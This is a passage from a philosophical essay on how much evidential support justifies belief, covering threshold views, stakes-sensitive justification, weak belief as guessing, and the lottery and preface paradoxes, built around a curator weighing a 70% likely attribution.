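| *W* = 9*R* | 90% | 10% to 90% | −2*R* | Suspension |

At 70%, the curator should believe the attribution if she counts an error as less than 7/3 times as bad as a truth is good (*W* < 7/3 *R*), and suspend judgment if she counts it as worse than that.

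The important assumption is that suspension scores the same whether the proposition is true or false, not that this score is exactly 0. If the fixed score were different, one could measure *R* and *W* from it and get a threshold in the same way.

### How Feldman and Conee's view fits in

The first row of the table looks like Feldman and Conee's view. When *W* = *R*, belief is best whenever the proposition is more likely than its negation, and the range for suspension shrinks to a single point. Carl Hempel set both values at 1 in 1962, but he departed from the threshold view by also requiring a person to believe everything that follows from her beliefs.

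The calculation does not quite match Feldman and Conee's view that suspension is *the* justified attitude toward balanced evidence. At 50%, with *W* = *R*, believing has an expected score of 0.5*R* − 0.5*R* = 0. Disbelieving and suspending also score 0, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer any of them. Suspension is strictly better at 50% only if *W* is greater than *R*, and then it is also better just above and below 50%. If an error is 2% worse than a truth is good, for instance, the threshold for belief is about 50.5%. No choice of *R* and *W* makes suspension best at exactly 50% and nowhere else. Feldman and Conee could add a rule that one suspends in a tie, but the two aims would not explain the rule.

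Dorst uses the coin to argue that *W* must be greater than *R*, meaning that a reasonable person cares more about avoiding errors than about having true beliefs. Consider someone who believes both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. She is certain to have one true belief and one false one, for a total of *R* − *W*. If she cared more about truths than about errors, this total would be positive and she would do better to believe both than to believe neither, which is absurd. If she cared about them equally, the total would be 0 and believing both would be as good as believing neither, which is almost as bad.

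This seems right, and it rules out *W* = *R*. But any *W* above *R* would fit the case, including one that puts the threshold at 50.5%, which would give nearly all of Feldman and Conee's verdicts. The coin shows that there should be some room for suspension on unbalanced evidence, but not that there is enough room for the curator.

The derivation also makes assumptions that some philosophers reject. It treats a rational attitude as one that a person can expect to promote accuracy, much as a rational investment is one she can expect to make money. Critics such as Selim Berker deny that rational belief works this way. The calculation also needs credences to start from, though Daniel Rothschild has a result that doesn't. If someone's beliefs could not come from any set of credences combined with a threshold *t*, then there are some scores for her beliefs, all with the ratio of *W* to *R* that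 gives *t*, on which other beliefs would have done better however the world turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reasonably questions how much this proves, since the scores on which she does badly might not be her own, and it is unclear why she should care about doing badly by someone else's.

### Is every threshold arbitrary?

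The derivation explains how the threshold depends on how good truths are and how bad errors are, but it doesn't settle those values. It gives a threshold of 90% if errors are nine times as bad as truths are good, but someone can still ask why they are nine times as bad, and not eight or two. *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (Fantl and McGrath 2002) quotes David Owens, who presses this point against evidentialists. He asks them to say, in purely evidential terms, how much evidence it takes to justify a belief, and thinks they cannot.

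One reply is that belief is vague. In *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* (2008), Ganson compares saying that someone believes something with saying that a pizza is hot or that a child is thin. No exact temperature makes a pizza hot, but some pizzas are clearly hot. Likewise, a credence of 0.9999 may clearly be enough for belief, and 0.5 clearly not enough, even if there is no exact point at which belief begins. If so, it is a mistake to demand a reason for choosing 90% over 89% as the threshold.

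That is a fair answer to a complaint about precision, but Owens is also asking why belief begins roughly where it does. Even a vague boundary has a rough location. "Thin" has no sharp limit, but it is clear why it applies to people at the low end of the range of weights and not to people in the middle. Someone who says that belief begins around 90% still has to explain why it doesn't begin around 60%. The reply would also give the curator little help. Her 70% might well fall in the unclear region, in which case there may be no definite answer for her.

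Feldman and Conee can answer Owens better than anyone who prefers a higher threshold. They can say, in purely evidential terms, that a belief needs more support than its negation has. One half is a natural threshold in a way that 90% is not. The only other natural threshold is certainty, which would leave people with very few justified beliefs. This advantage is probably the best reason to tolerate what their view implies about the forty boxes.

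Another reply is that there is no single correct balance between truth and error. James thought that people could reasonably weigh his two aims differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Thomas Kelly, concludes that two people who share all their evidence and agree about the probability can then differ over whether to believe, and each can be right by their own values. Suppose that the evidence makes a proposition 65% likely, and that this is the only reasonable credence to have. Someone who sets *R* at 1 and *W* at 2 has a threshold of about 67%, so she should suspend judgment. Someone who sets *R* at 2 and *W* at 3 has a threshold of 60%, so he should believe.

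This is awkward for evidentialists, because if justified belief depends on how a person weighs truth against error, it doesn't depend on her evidence alone. An evidentialist can insist that only one weighting is reasonable, but Owens will then ask which one.

Dorst thinks that the values vary with what an inquiry is about. Chemists might praise a report on a drug company for its accuracy while economists ridicule it for its inaccuracy, even though both groups agree about all the facts, because they care about different questions. This is plausible, but caring more about a question doesn't by itself change the threshold, which rises only if errors become worse relative to the value of being right. Suppose that a true belief about the basic laws of physics has a value of 10 and a false one has a value of −20, while a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park has a value of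 1 and a false one has a value of −2. The physics matters ten times as much, but the threshold is two thirds in both cases.

### What is at stake

How much support a belief needs may depend on practical stakes. Fantl and McGrath describe two travellers at Back Bay Station in Boston. The first is going to see friends in Providence and doesn't much mind whether the train makes the small stops along the way. She asks a man next to her, who says it does, because he was told so when he bought his ticket. She believes him, and she seems justified. The second traveller's career depends on getting to Foxboro, one of the small stops. She overhears the same kind of conversation, but thinks the man may have misheard or the ticket-seller may have misunderstood him. She doesn't seem justified in believing that the train stops in Foxboro, and it seems she ought to check.

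The travellers have the same evidence. Having a lot to lose doesn't usually make it any more or less likely that a train will stop somewhere. So if the first is justified and the second is not, evidence alone doesn't determine who is justified, and evidentialism is false.

Fantl and McGrath admit that these intuitions are not strong enough to refute evidentialism. They also think that Owens's appeal to a believer's needs and interests is incomplete, because it includes no rule for how much evidence a given need requires. Their argument is meant to supply that rule. Suppose you know that the train stops in Foxboro and that, if it does, boarding it now is the best thing you can do. Then you know that boarding is the best thing you can do, so it is rational to board. It would be very odd to say, "I know that it stops there, and I know that in that case I should board, but I had better not."

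The argument also works when you don't know what would be best. In the card game Hearts, it is usually wise to play your ace of diamonds early if someone leads a diamond, but you might be unlucky and have to take the queen of spades, so you don't know that playing the ace will turn out better than playing the two. Still, if it is rational to prefer the ace *given* that someone has led a diamond, and you know that someone has, then it is rational to prefer the ace.

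Finally, Fantl and McGrath extend the argument from knowledge to justification. Two people can have the same evidence and basic preferences even though one knows a proposition and the other is justified in believing it but doesn't know it, perhaps because in her case it is false. What it is rational for them to do depends on their evidence and preferences, so whatever is rational for the one who knows is rational for the other too. Fantl and McGrath conclude that a person is justified in believing a proposition only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. This means that the actions that are rational for her are the same ones that would be rational for her given that the proposition is true.

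The first traveller meets the condition because she should board without checking, whether or not we take it as given that the train stops in Foxboro. The second traveller fails it because she should check, even though checking would be a small waste of time given that the train stops there.

Suppose that the museum's catalogue is ready except for the curator's entry on this picture. If she sends it to the printer today with the painter's name in it and she is right, the museum saves £1,000 in late fees. If she is wrong, reprinting will cost £9,000. At 70%, printing today would cost the museum £2,000 on average, compared with waiting for the laboratory. Given that the painter made the picture, she should print, but at 70% she should wait, so she isn't justified in believing the attribution. The break-even point is 90%, which comes from the same formula as in the accuracy argument, with pounds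 in place of epistemic value. If being wrong cost only £1,000, the break-even point would be 50%, and 70% would be enough to print.

Under this condition, you can be justified in believing something even when it is rational to check it. Suppose that someone offers you a large reward for finding out whether today is Tuesday, and you already have plenty of evidence that it is. It is rational to check, but it would be just as rational given that it *is* Tuesday, so you can still be justified in believing it. Rewards and penalties for the belief itself don't affect your justification either. If someone threatens you with great pain for believing that a certain person is president, you have a reason to get rid of the belief whether or not he is president. Fantl and McGrath therefore don't confuse Sally's evidence about her husband with the damage that the belief would do to her marriage.

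At the other extreme, the condition can be very demanding. Suppose a person faces a choice in which she would gain a little if a claim is true and suffer an infinite loss if it is false. The claim then meets the condition only if its probability is 1. Fantl and McGrath accept this and point out that such choices are rare.

But the condition cannot fix the threshold on its own. Suppose that nothing the curator might do this week depends on who made the picture. Then the same actions are rational for her whether or not we assume that the painter made it, so she meets the condition. She would also meet it if the attribution were only 10% likely, and she is obviously not justified in believing it then. This is no objection to Fantl and McGrath's condition, which they offer only as a necessary one. But it means that stakes can explain why the required level of support rises, not what that level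 is when little is at stake. Owens's question therefore still arises for all the idle beliefs people have about history, distant places and other people's trains.

### Stakes as a condition on belief

Ganson agrees that stakes matter but explains why differently, starting from what it takes to believe something. People who say they believe something but refuse to act on it seem not to be really convinced. Ganson therefore suggests that someone counts as believing a proposition in her circumstances only if she is confident enough to be willing to act as if it were true. If a person's confidence should also match her evidence, then she is justified in believing the proposition only if her evidence supports a level of confidence at which she would be willing to act on it.

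This keeps practical matters separate from the evidence. The two travellers have the same support and are justified in the same credence, but one needs a higher credence than the other for it to amount to belief. One can say the same of the curator on the day the printer calls. Her evidence for the attribution is no weaker than it was in the morning, but a sensible person would no longer be willing to go ahead at 70% confidence.

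Someone who is bad at making decisions can satisfy one explanation's condition and fail the other's. Suppose a compulsive gambler's confidence matches his evidence, but he is willing to risk far too much on it. He satisfies Ganson's condition, because his evidence supports a level of confidence at which he is willing to act, but he fails Fantl and McGrath's, because it isn't rational for him to act as if he were right. Ganson is inclined to call his belief unreasonable, but adds that this criticism cannot be purely epistemic, since there is nothing wrong with his confidence. That seems right, because the gambler's fault is in how he bets.

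Ganson's view also has an odd result. The curator can believe the attribution in the morning and stop believing it when the printer calls, although she has learned nothing new about the picture and is exactly as confident as before. A defender can reply that people who suddenly have a lot to lose often say, "Well, I don't know." But it is also natural to say that she still believes the attribution but has decided not to risk £9,000 on it.

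### The evidentialist's answer

Evidentialists have several ways to explain our intuitions about the travellers without letting stakes affect epistemic justification. Foley distinguishes epistemically rational belief from responsible belief. Epistemically rational belief depends only on the aim of having accurate and comprehensive beliefs now. Responsible belief also depends on a person's other goals and how much time she has, so its standards rise when the issue is important. On this view, the travellers are equally rational in believing the man, but the second would be irresponsible not to check. Keith Lehrer thinks the intuitions are about conversation. When a lot depends on something you know, it may still be wrong to tell people that you know it, because they will rely on your word.

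Either explanation could be right about the stations, but neither answers the argument that Fantl and McGrath built to avoid relying on intuitions. A better answer starts from their definition of "justified", on which a person is justified in believing something when her evidence is good enough for her to know it. They add that someone can have a good deal of justification and still fall short of this, as with a person who thinks on statistical grounds that her lottery ticket will lose. The last step of their argument depends on that definition, because it compares a justified believer with someone who has the same evidence and *knows*. If a belief can be justified on less evidence than knowledge requires, there may be no such person. Evidence that makes it 70% likely that the painter made the picture isn't enough for anyone to know it, so there is no knower to compare the curator with, and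 the argument doesn't apply to her.

Feldman and Conee can therefore accept a good part of it. They already distinguish between the modest support that belief needs and the much greater support that knowledge needs. Perhaps knowledge needs more support when the stakes are higher, but evidence alone would still settle how well supported a belief is and whether it has enough support to be justified in their sense. Both travellers may believe that the train stops in Foxboro, but the second should still check, because believing something doesn't always make it wise to act on it. Likewise, the curator may believe the attribution and still keep the catalogue back. The defence of their view depends mostly on the clarification about action, which looked like a minor addition.

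This answer is less useful to evidentialists who want a high threshold. If they think belief needs evidence good enough for knowledge, Fantl and McGrath's argument applies to them directly. If they set the threshold somewhere in between, they avoid that argument but face Owens's challenge, because they must justify their threshold without appealing to what the believer has to gain or lose.

People's evidence may itself depend on what they are doing. Fantl and McGrath treat it as common ground that the travellers have the same evidence, but Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, argues that evidence can vary with a person's interests. Parveen notices her old friend Rahul across a restaurant. The light isn't perfect and she is surprised to see him, but his presence would ordinarily count as part of her evidence. She then plays a game in which she wins money by choosing one of two sentences and saying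 correctly whether it is true. The sentences are "Two plus two equals four" and "Rahul is in the restaurant". The sensible choice is the arithmetic. If Rahul's presence were still part of her evidence, however, the second sentence would be just as safe, so Weatherson thinks it is no longer part of her evidence. If that is right, an evidentialist could say that the second traveller has less evidence than the first and keep the principle that the same evidence justifies the same beliefs. But she would have to let practical interests decide what counts as evidence, which is not what evidentialists intended.

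## Whether believing is a weaker state than being sure

How much support a belief needs depends on what kind of state belief is. If the curator believes the attribution only when she is ready to put it in the catalogue without a question mark, 70% looks like too little. But if the museum's director asked her who made the picture, she could say, "I think it's his, but I'm not sure," and nobody would accuse her of jumping to conclusions. If that answer reports a belief, then partial justification often permits belief.

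In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that such answers do report beliefs. On their view, believing something requires only thinking it likely, which doesn't normally entitle anyone to assert it. They reject entitlement equality, their name for the thesis that a person needs exactly as much evidence to believe something as to assert it. The thesis is appealing because asserting something seems to be a way of passing on a belief, and it would be odd if a belief were good enough to hold but not to pass on. Hawthorne and colleagues think people have such beliefs all the time.

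### Four arguments from ordinary speech

"It's raining, but I'm not sure it is" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it is" sounds fine. Hawthorne and colleagues conclude that someone can be entitled to believe that it's raining while being too unsure to assert it. Their argument assumes that a report that sounds fine usually describes a reasonable state of mind. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, defends this assumption by pointing out that people quickly notice reports of irrational states of mind. They would suspect confusion in a speaker who said "I think that it's raining and that it isn't", but not in one who thinks it will rain while knowing there is a fair chance that it won't.

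Lotteries provide another argument. Someone who holds one of a hundred tickets shouldn't flatly assert that it will lose, or take that for granted when someone offers her a penny for the ticket. But it seems reasonable for her to believe that it will lose. Hawthorne and colleagues add that the lottery paradox, which starts from such beliefs, would trouble only people who find them reasonable.

People can't easily use "think" and "believe" to describe different states, which counts against the possible reply that "think" is the weaker word. "Tim thinks it's raining, but he doesn't believe that it is" sounds contradictory, and so does saying that Tim is of the opinion that it will rain but doesn't go so far as to believe it. Replacing "he doesn't believe" with "he isn't sure" removes the contradiction. Hawthorne and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that even suspecting or half-expecting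 something may be enough for believing it. They compare "believe" to "open", since a door that is open to any degree is open.

Their remaining argument concerns negation. When someone says "I don't think she's coming", listeners usually take him to mean that he thinks she isn't coming. Linguists call this neg-raising, because the speaker puts the "not" higher in the sentence than he means it. It also happens with "want", "like" and "advise", but not with "need", "love", "command" or "be sure". Someone who isn't sure that she's coming need not be sure that she isn't. According to Hawthorne and colleagues, only weak mental-state verbs allow neg-raising, so "believe" and "think" are probably weak too. Weakness would help explain this inference. If thinking that she's coming is just finding it more likely than not, then anyone who has weighed the odds and doesn't think so must find it more likely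 that she isn't, unless he finds the odds exactly even. If thinking required near certainty, he would think neither across a wide range of middling confidence.

### The favourite that will probably lose

Belief seems to need even less in the horse race, a case that Hawthorne and colleagues credit to Jeremy Goodman. Horse A has a 45% chance of winning, B has 28% and C has 27%. It seems fine to say "I think A will win", although A is more likely to lose. If this is a belief, then thinking something likely has to mean something like thinking it more likely than the alternatives one has in view, rather than more likely than not.

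Holguín uses a lottery with a hundred tickets to make the same point. One person has bought 48 of them, and 52 other people have one each. If someone asked who you think will win, you could reasonably name the person with 48. A critic might say that the question assumes there is someone you think will win, and that you are only playing along. Holguín replies that people don't play along when asked who they are *sure* will win, but say "No one". You can also say "I think she'll win" without being asked.

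Now suppose that Ann has two of the hundred tickets and 98 other people have one each. Her chance of winning is 2%, twice that of any rival, whereas horse A is only about 1.6 times as likely to win as horse B. But "I think Ann will win" sounds much rasher than "I think A will win". So being well ahead of every alternative doesn't seem to be enough. Holguín disagrees. He holds that one may always name the most likely winner, however small the chance. As the chance shrinks, it becomes more tempting to say "I don't know", but he thinks this doesn't make naming a winner irrational.

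The horse race also shows that what it is natural to believe depends on the question. If someone asks "Who will win?", it is natural to think that A will. If someone asks "Will A win, or not?", it is natural to think not, since the chance that A will lose is 55%. The evidence is the same, but in the first question the alternatives to A are two weaker horses, and in the second the only alternative is that A loses.

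The threshold view faces a problem, at least if belief is the state that "think" reports. Suppose that one racegoer's evidence gives A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, while another's gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. The first may think that A will win, but the second may not, because her evidence favours B, even though she has more support for A's winning than he does. No threshold for A can fit both cases, even if it moves with the context, because 45% meets any threshold that 40% meets.

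### Belief as a best guess

Holguín explains these patterns by proposing that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. He borrows from linguistics the idea that a question is a set of complete answers, exactly one of which is true. "Who will win?" has three complete answers and "Will A win?" has two. A guess may be a single complete answer or several joined by "or". Someone who thinks only that A or B will win has made a less specific guess than someone who thinks A will, and someone who says "One of the three" has taken no stand.

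In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) study what makes a guess reasonable. In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Based on what earlier applicants did, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange one because it skips Harvard, even though it has a 70% chance of being right and "Yale or Harvard" has only a 68% chance. Holguín's rule is that a guess must not leave out any complete answer that is at least as likely as one it includes. For Latif, this permits exactly four guesses: Yale alone, the two most likely schools, the three most likely, or all four.

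Dorst and Mandelkern derive a similar rule from a trade-off between being right and saying something informative. A false guess is worth 0. A true guess is worth more the more answers it rules out. If *P* is the probability that the guess is true and *Q* is the proportion of complete answers it rules out, its expected value is

*P* × *J*<sup>*Q*</sup>,

where *J*, named after William James, is 1 or more and measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. Swapping Stanford for Harvard in a guess rules out just as many answers and is more likely to be right, so a guess that skips a likelier answer can never be best. But which of the other guesses is best depends on *J*.

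| Guess | Chance of being right | Answers ruled out | Best when *J* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3 of 4 | above 10.25 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 2 of 4 | 2.80 to 10.25 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1 of 4 | 1.67 to 2.80 |
| One of the four | 100% | none | 1 to 1.67 |

In the accuracy argument for the threshold view, all true beliefs about a question had the same value, so a belief was worth having only if it was probable enough. Here a more specific true belief has more value, so a guess with a 38% chance of being true can be better than a less specific one with a 68% chance.

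The formula also suggests why Ann's case feels different from the others. Naming horse A is the best guess when *J* is above about 4.3, and naming the person with 48 tickets is best when *J* is above about 3. In Ann's case, *J* has to be above 1.5<sup>99</sup>, which is more than a hundred quadrillion. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of *J*, so they have to call the guess permissible, but nobody cares that much about being specific. A limit on reasonable values of *J* would rule out the guess in Ann's case and still allow naming horse A, though someone would then have to say where the limit is.

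Their treatment of ties is harder to accept. They allow a person to guess that a fair coin will land heads, because no other guess is better. That is fine for a guess, but if beliefs are best guesses, she may also *believe* that it will land heads, and this was supposed to be a clear case of a belief with no justification. Holguín's version avoids this result because it rules out guesses that omit an equally likely answer, as "heads" does.

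### What the guessing view says about the curator

The curator's question has two complete answers, that the painter made the picture and that he didn't. Guessing that he did has an expected value of 0.7√*J*, and taking no stand has a value of 1, so the guess is better when *J* is above about 2. She may therefore either believe the attribution today or decline to. On Feldman and Conee's low standard, only believing it would be justified. The guessing view is more plausible about the forty boxes, since a curator who has opened just one can reasonably say that she has no view yet.

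However, changing the question can change the answer one would give. Holguín imagines that James Bond has a 40% probability of being in London and a 20% probability of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. One would say London if asked which city he is in, but Germany if asked which country. Similarly, suppose the museum curator asks who made the picture *and in which decade*. The 70% probability that the painter made it might be split over three decades as 28%, 24% and 18%, while the 30% probability that a pupil made it falls entirely within one decade. The most likely complete answer is then that a pupil made it in that decade. Relative to this question, she may think that a pupil made the picture, although her evidence makes it 70% likely that the painter did.

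Holguín accepts results like this. He says that "think" implicitly refers to a question, so thinking that Bond is in London and thinking that he is in Germany are answers to different questions and don't conflict. Nobody would say both together, but he notes that speakers often don't notice such shifts. In one sense Ann can speak Finnish, since she could learn it, and in another she can speak only English, yet saying both together sounds absurd. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) raises the worry that a rational inquirer's best guesses ought to cohere. If A is her best guess about who will win, she should also guess "yes" when someone asks whether A will win. The paper argues that this requirement conflicts with guessing the likeliest answer, and that a familiar sort of appeal to context doesn't remove the conflict. The conflict seems tolerable for a mere guess, but it would be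 a serious defect in a state the museum was going to rely on.

Holguín holds that someone who thinks a horse with a 10% chance will win shouldn't assert that it will, take it for granted in her plans or bet on it at even money. He also holds that evidence often leaves open what to think. Two people with the same credences about a race can give different answers when asked who they think will win, and he concludes that what each of them thinks is partly a matter of choice. He says that if this is what belief is, almost every theory of belief is false. But this could equally be a reason to doubt that those theories were about the state he describes.

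Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, is not convinced that the rule for guesses is right either. He recalls a baseball podcast on which one host asked what would happen the first time a famous young player batted in the major leagues. The other host gave a percentage for each outcome and wouldn't say more. The first guessed a walk, which wasn't the most likely outcome. Clarke can see why someone might refuse to go beyond the percentages, but if guessing is reasonable at all, he sees nothing wrong with guessing a walk. He suspects that philosophers who disagree have been influenced by their training in probability, and would like evidence about how other people guess.

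### Is "I think" only a hedge?

Another reply is that the sentences sound fine but don't report beliefs. According to Jason Stanley, a speaker who says "I believe it's raining" is giving qualified support to the claim that it's raining, much as if she had said "It's raining, probably". Hawthorne and colleagues object that this would separate what "believe" means from what people use it to say, without systematically explaining why. But linguists have studied such uses in detail. Nagel (2018) surveys their work in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox* and finds wide agreement that "I think" has various functions, in many of which it loses its literal meaning.

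Clarke adds that "I believe" could work as a hedge even if speakers used it literally. When Abraham Lincoln asked whether Simon Cameron would steal, Thaddeus Stevens supposedly answered that Cameron would not steal a red-hot stove. Stevens was calling Cameron a thief, and the remark would have made that point just as well if Cameron would in fact have stolen the stove, making it literally false. Similarly, the curator's "I think it's his" might be acceptable because it conveys that she has some evidence, even if she doesn't, strictly speaking, believe the attribution.

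This is a good reason not to put much weight on first-person sentences, but it applies less well to reports about other people. When the director tells a colleague, "She thinks it's his, but she isn't sure," he is describing the curator, not softening a claim of his own about the picture, and his sentence sounds just as good as hers. Holguín also points out that "I think" presumably makes a good hedge *because* thinking something requires so little evidence.

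The arguments from lotteries and negation are less secure. Nagel finds that some philosophers consider it obvious that one should *not* believe one's ticket will lose. Clarke thinks the paradox can trouble people simply because they feel pulled both ways, since losing is nearly certain but not quite. Neg-raising varies between languages and even between near-synonyms. German "hoffen" allows it and English "hope" does not, but that is no reason to think that English speakers hope more strongly. Within English, "want" allows it freely and "desire" hardly at all. Clarke notes that Rothschild himself now regards neg-raising as merely suggestive.

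### Concluding, holding and being satisfied

In his main argument, Clarke grants that "believe" and "think" are weak, but objects that English has many other ways of saying what people believe. To find some, he compared English translations of a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans, which render one Greek verb as "we hold", "we maintain", "we conclude" and several other phrases. He then looked for everyday uses of these phrases and applied the same tests to four of them: "has concluded that", "is satisfied that", "holds that" and "maintains that".

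Clarke also changes the example sentences. Hawthorne and colleagues mostly use sentences about rain, and people who are discussing whether it will rain usually take for granted that nobody knows. Clarke instead uses sentences about whether it's legal to turn right at a certain junction. If Tim hasn't concluded that it's legal, it doesn't follow that he has concluded that it's illegal, so "has concluded" doesn't allow neg-raising. It also isn't contradictory to say that Tim thinks it's legal but isn't satisfied that it is. We would expect both results if concluding and being satisfied are stronger than thinking.

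They are weaker than being certain, though. A team doctor might be satisfied that a player is fit even though only invasive tests could make her certain. Clarke infers that people ordinarily recognise a state between thinking something likely and being certain of it, and that the standards for this state could be the same as those for assertion. He offers this to defend entitlement equality against Hawthorne and colleagues, not to prove it.

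One could object that "concluded" attributes more than a belief, since a person can believe things she never worked out. Clarke replies that the stronger state need not be simple and might consist in believing something as a result of weighing the evidence decisively. This seems to be enough for his purpose. It is natural to say that the curator at 70% *thinks* the painter made the picture but *has not concluded* that he did. We couldn't describe her this way using only the word "believe".

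### One word or two states

Other philosophers think that "believe" itself has a stronger sense. In *‘Belief’ and Belief*, Marcus imagines a trial in which Jana, who fired a gun at a man, tells the prosecutor that she believed it was empty and only meant to scare him. The prosecutor asks why she didn't check, if she merely believed it. Jana answers that she saw no need. She had carefully examined a gun, but it turned out not to be the one she fired. Marcus says that the prosecutor took "believed" in a weak sense, in which a person acts on something while aware that she doesn't know it, but that Jana meant a state that seemed to her just like knowledge. He explains this stronger sense with a formula of Timothy Williamson's.

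Hawthorne and colleagues deny that "believe" is ambiguous. If it had a weak and a strong sense, they argue, one could attribute belief in the weak sense and deny it in the strong sense. Yet "He's of the opinion that it will rain, but he doesn't believe it" sounds contradictory. Clarke gives an example that doesn't sound contradictory, in which a detective looking for a missing man says, "I think he's dead, but I won't believe it until I see the body."

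Jana's case does not settle whether "believe" has a strong sense that means being sure. "Eaten" can describe someone who had a sandwich or someone who had five courses, without having a separate meaning for each. Likewise, "believed" may apply both to people who are sure and to people who are not, and the prosecutor may have guessed wrongly which Jana was. There is also some evidence against a strong sense. If a friend says that he has no money left in his account, one can ask, "Are you sure you don't?", but it would be odd to ask, "Do you believe you don't?" If "believe" had a strong sense, the second question would be sensible too.

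The case for two *states* is much better than the case for two senses. Being sure the gun was empty, as Jana was, is different from thinking it was probably empty, whatever the word "believed" means. Logins, in *Two-State Solution to the Lottery Paradox*, also argues that the label "belief" covers two distinct states of confidence. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, hold that what people think and what they are sure of should both guide what they do, but in quite different ways. Even Hawthorne and colleagues allow that a state stronger than thinking and weaker than certainty might be useful in theory, and deny only that it is what people ordinarily mean by "belief".

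If both states exist, the curator has a justified answer to the director's question. She may think that the painter made the picture, and keep thinking so while she waits for the laboratory, because this doesn't commit her to treating the matter as closed. Feldman and Conee's low standard is plausible for this weaker state, except that it is too strict in the case of horse A, where the proposition believed has less support than its negation.

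The weak state may not be outright belief. The racegoer who thinks that A will win doesn't seem to take this to be true. If A loses, she will have guessed wrong, but she will hardly be surprised. Fantl and McGrath defend the requirement that a belief be safe to act on. That requirement makes little sense for a state that people can reasonably be in when they expect to be wrong, but much more sense for the curator's conclusion.

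So the weakness of "think" doesn't settle whether the curator may believe the attribution outright. But it makes ordinary reports of what people "believe" a poor guide to the answer, because "believe" there may only mean "think". The same problem arises with the lottery. Someone who holds one of a hundred tickets has 99% support for the claim that it will lose, far more than the curator has for the attribution. She would readily say she thinks it will lose, but it is much less clear whether she may conclude that it will.

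## Why high probability may not be enough for belief

If belief requires 95% support, the ticket holder has more than enough to believe that her ticket will lose. But she has just as much support for believing the same about each of the other tickets. In 1961 Henry Kyburg showed that this leads to a paradox, and some philosophers have concluded that no probability short of certainty is enough for belief.

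### Two paradoxes

Suppose the ticket holder knows that the lottery is fair and that exactly one of the hundred tickets will win. Three principles about justification seem plausible:

1. A person is justified in believing anything that her evidence makes at least 95% likely.
2. If she is justified in believing each of several propositions, she is justified in believing their conjunction, which says that they are all true.
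3. She is never justified in believing a contradiction.

The first principle implies that she is justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100. The second, which philosophers call closure under conjunction, implies that she is justified in believing that every ticket will lose. She is also justified in believing that one ticket will win, since she knows it. By closure again, she is justified in believing that every ticket will lose and one will win, which the third principle rules out. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery gives the same result, such as one with a thousand tickets for a threshold of 99.9%.

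On the threshold view, closure fails long before the contradiction appears. The chance that tickets 1 to 5 will all lose is 95%, which is just enough for belief. Adding ticket 6 lowers the chance to 94%, which is below the threshold.

Makinson (1965) found a similar problem in the prefaces of books. Suppose the curator's catalogue makes 200 independent claims, each 99% likely on her evidence. The chance that they are all true is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.13. She may believe each claim, so by closure she may believe that the catalogue contains no errors, although it is 87% likely to contain at least one. A modest curator would write in the preface that some errors surely remain. If she believes this as well as every claim in the catalogue, her beliefs can't all be true, but Makinson thinks such an author is "rational though inconsistent".

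With these numbers, the chance of an error is 87%, so under a 95% threshold she can't believe that there is one and should suspend judgment about whether the catalogue is free of errors. But if the catalogue made 300 such claims, the chance of an error would be just over 95%, so she could believe every claim and also believe that at least one of them is false.

### Which principle to give up

Kyburg and Foley gave up closure. On their view, the ticket holder may believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. They must also allow her beliefs to be inconsistent with one another, since she knows that one of the hundred tickets will win. They can still say that no single belief of hers should be a contradiction.

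The accuracy argument for the threshold view makes this easier to accept. A threshold of 95% means an error is 19 times as bad as a truth is good. If the ticket holder believes of each ticket that it will lose, she is certain to have 99 true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 99*R* − 19*R* = 80*R*. If she suspends judgment about every ticket, she scores 0. Someone who weighs truth and error this way should therefore prefer the inconsistent beliefs.

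Closure is hard to give up, though. Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, doubts that believing several propositions differs psychologically from believing their conjunction. If someone filling in a truth table marks each of several propositions as true, we would describe him as believing that they are all true, even if he hesitated over the column for the conjunction. This is convincing for two or three propositions, but less so for the 200 claims in a catalogue, which nobody considers all at once. Someone who goes through the lottery tickets saying "This one will lose" may still be clear that there will be a winner.

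Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, also restrict the rules for combining beliefs. They keep the claim that high credence is sufficient for rational belief but give up the claim that it is necessary.

Gilbert Harman and Thomas Kroedel suggest that a person may believe that particular tickets will lose, as long as she doesn't believe this about too many at once. This would preserve closure. But Smith objects in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* that her justification for a new belief about a ticket would then depend on how many such beliefs she already had. Her belief about ticket 60 might be unjustified only because she formed it after the others, even though her evidence about every ticket is the same.

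Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps both closure and consistency by letting the threshold vary. A person's strongest belief, the one from which all her others follow, must be *stable*. This means that it would remain more likely than not if she learned anything compatible with it. In symbols, *B* is stable if

Pr(*B* | *Y*) > 1/2

for every possible piece of information *Y* that is compatible with *B* and has a probability above 0. Suppose the ticket holder's strongest belief is that ticket 1 will lose. She might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This is compatible with her belief, but it lowers its probability from 99% to 50%, so the belief isn't stable. The same goes for every other proposition that excludes any of the tickets. She may therefore believe only that some ticket will win.

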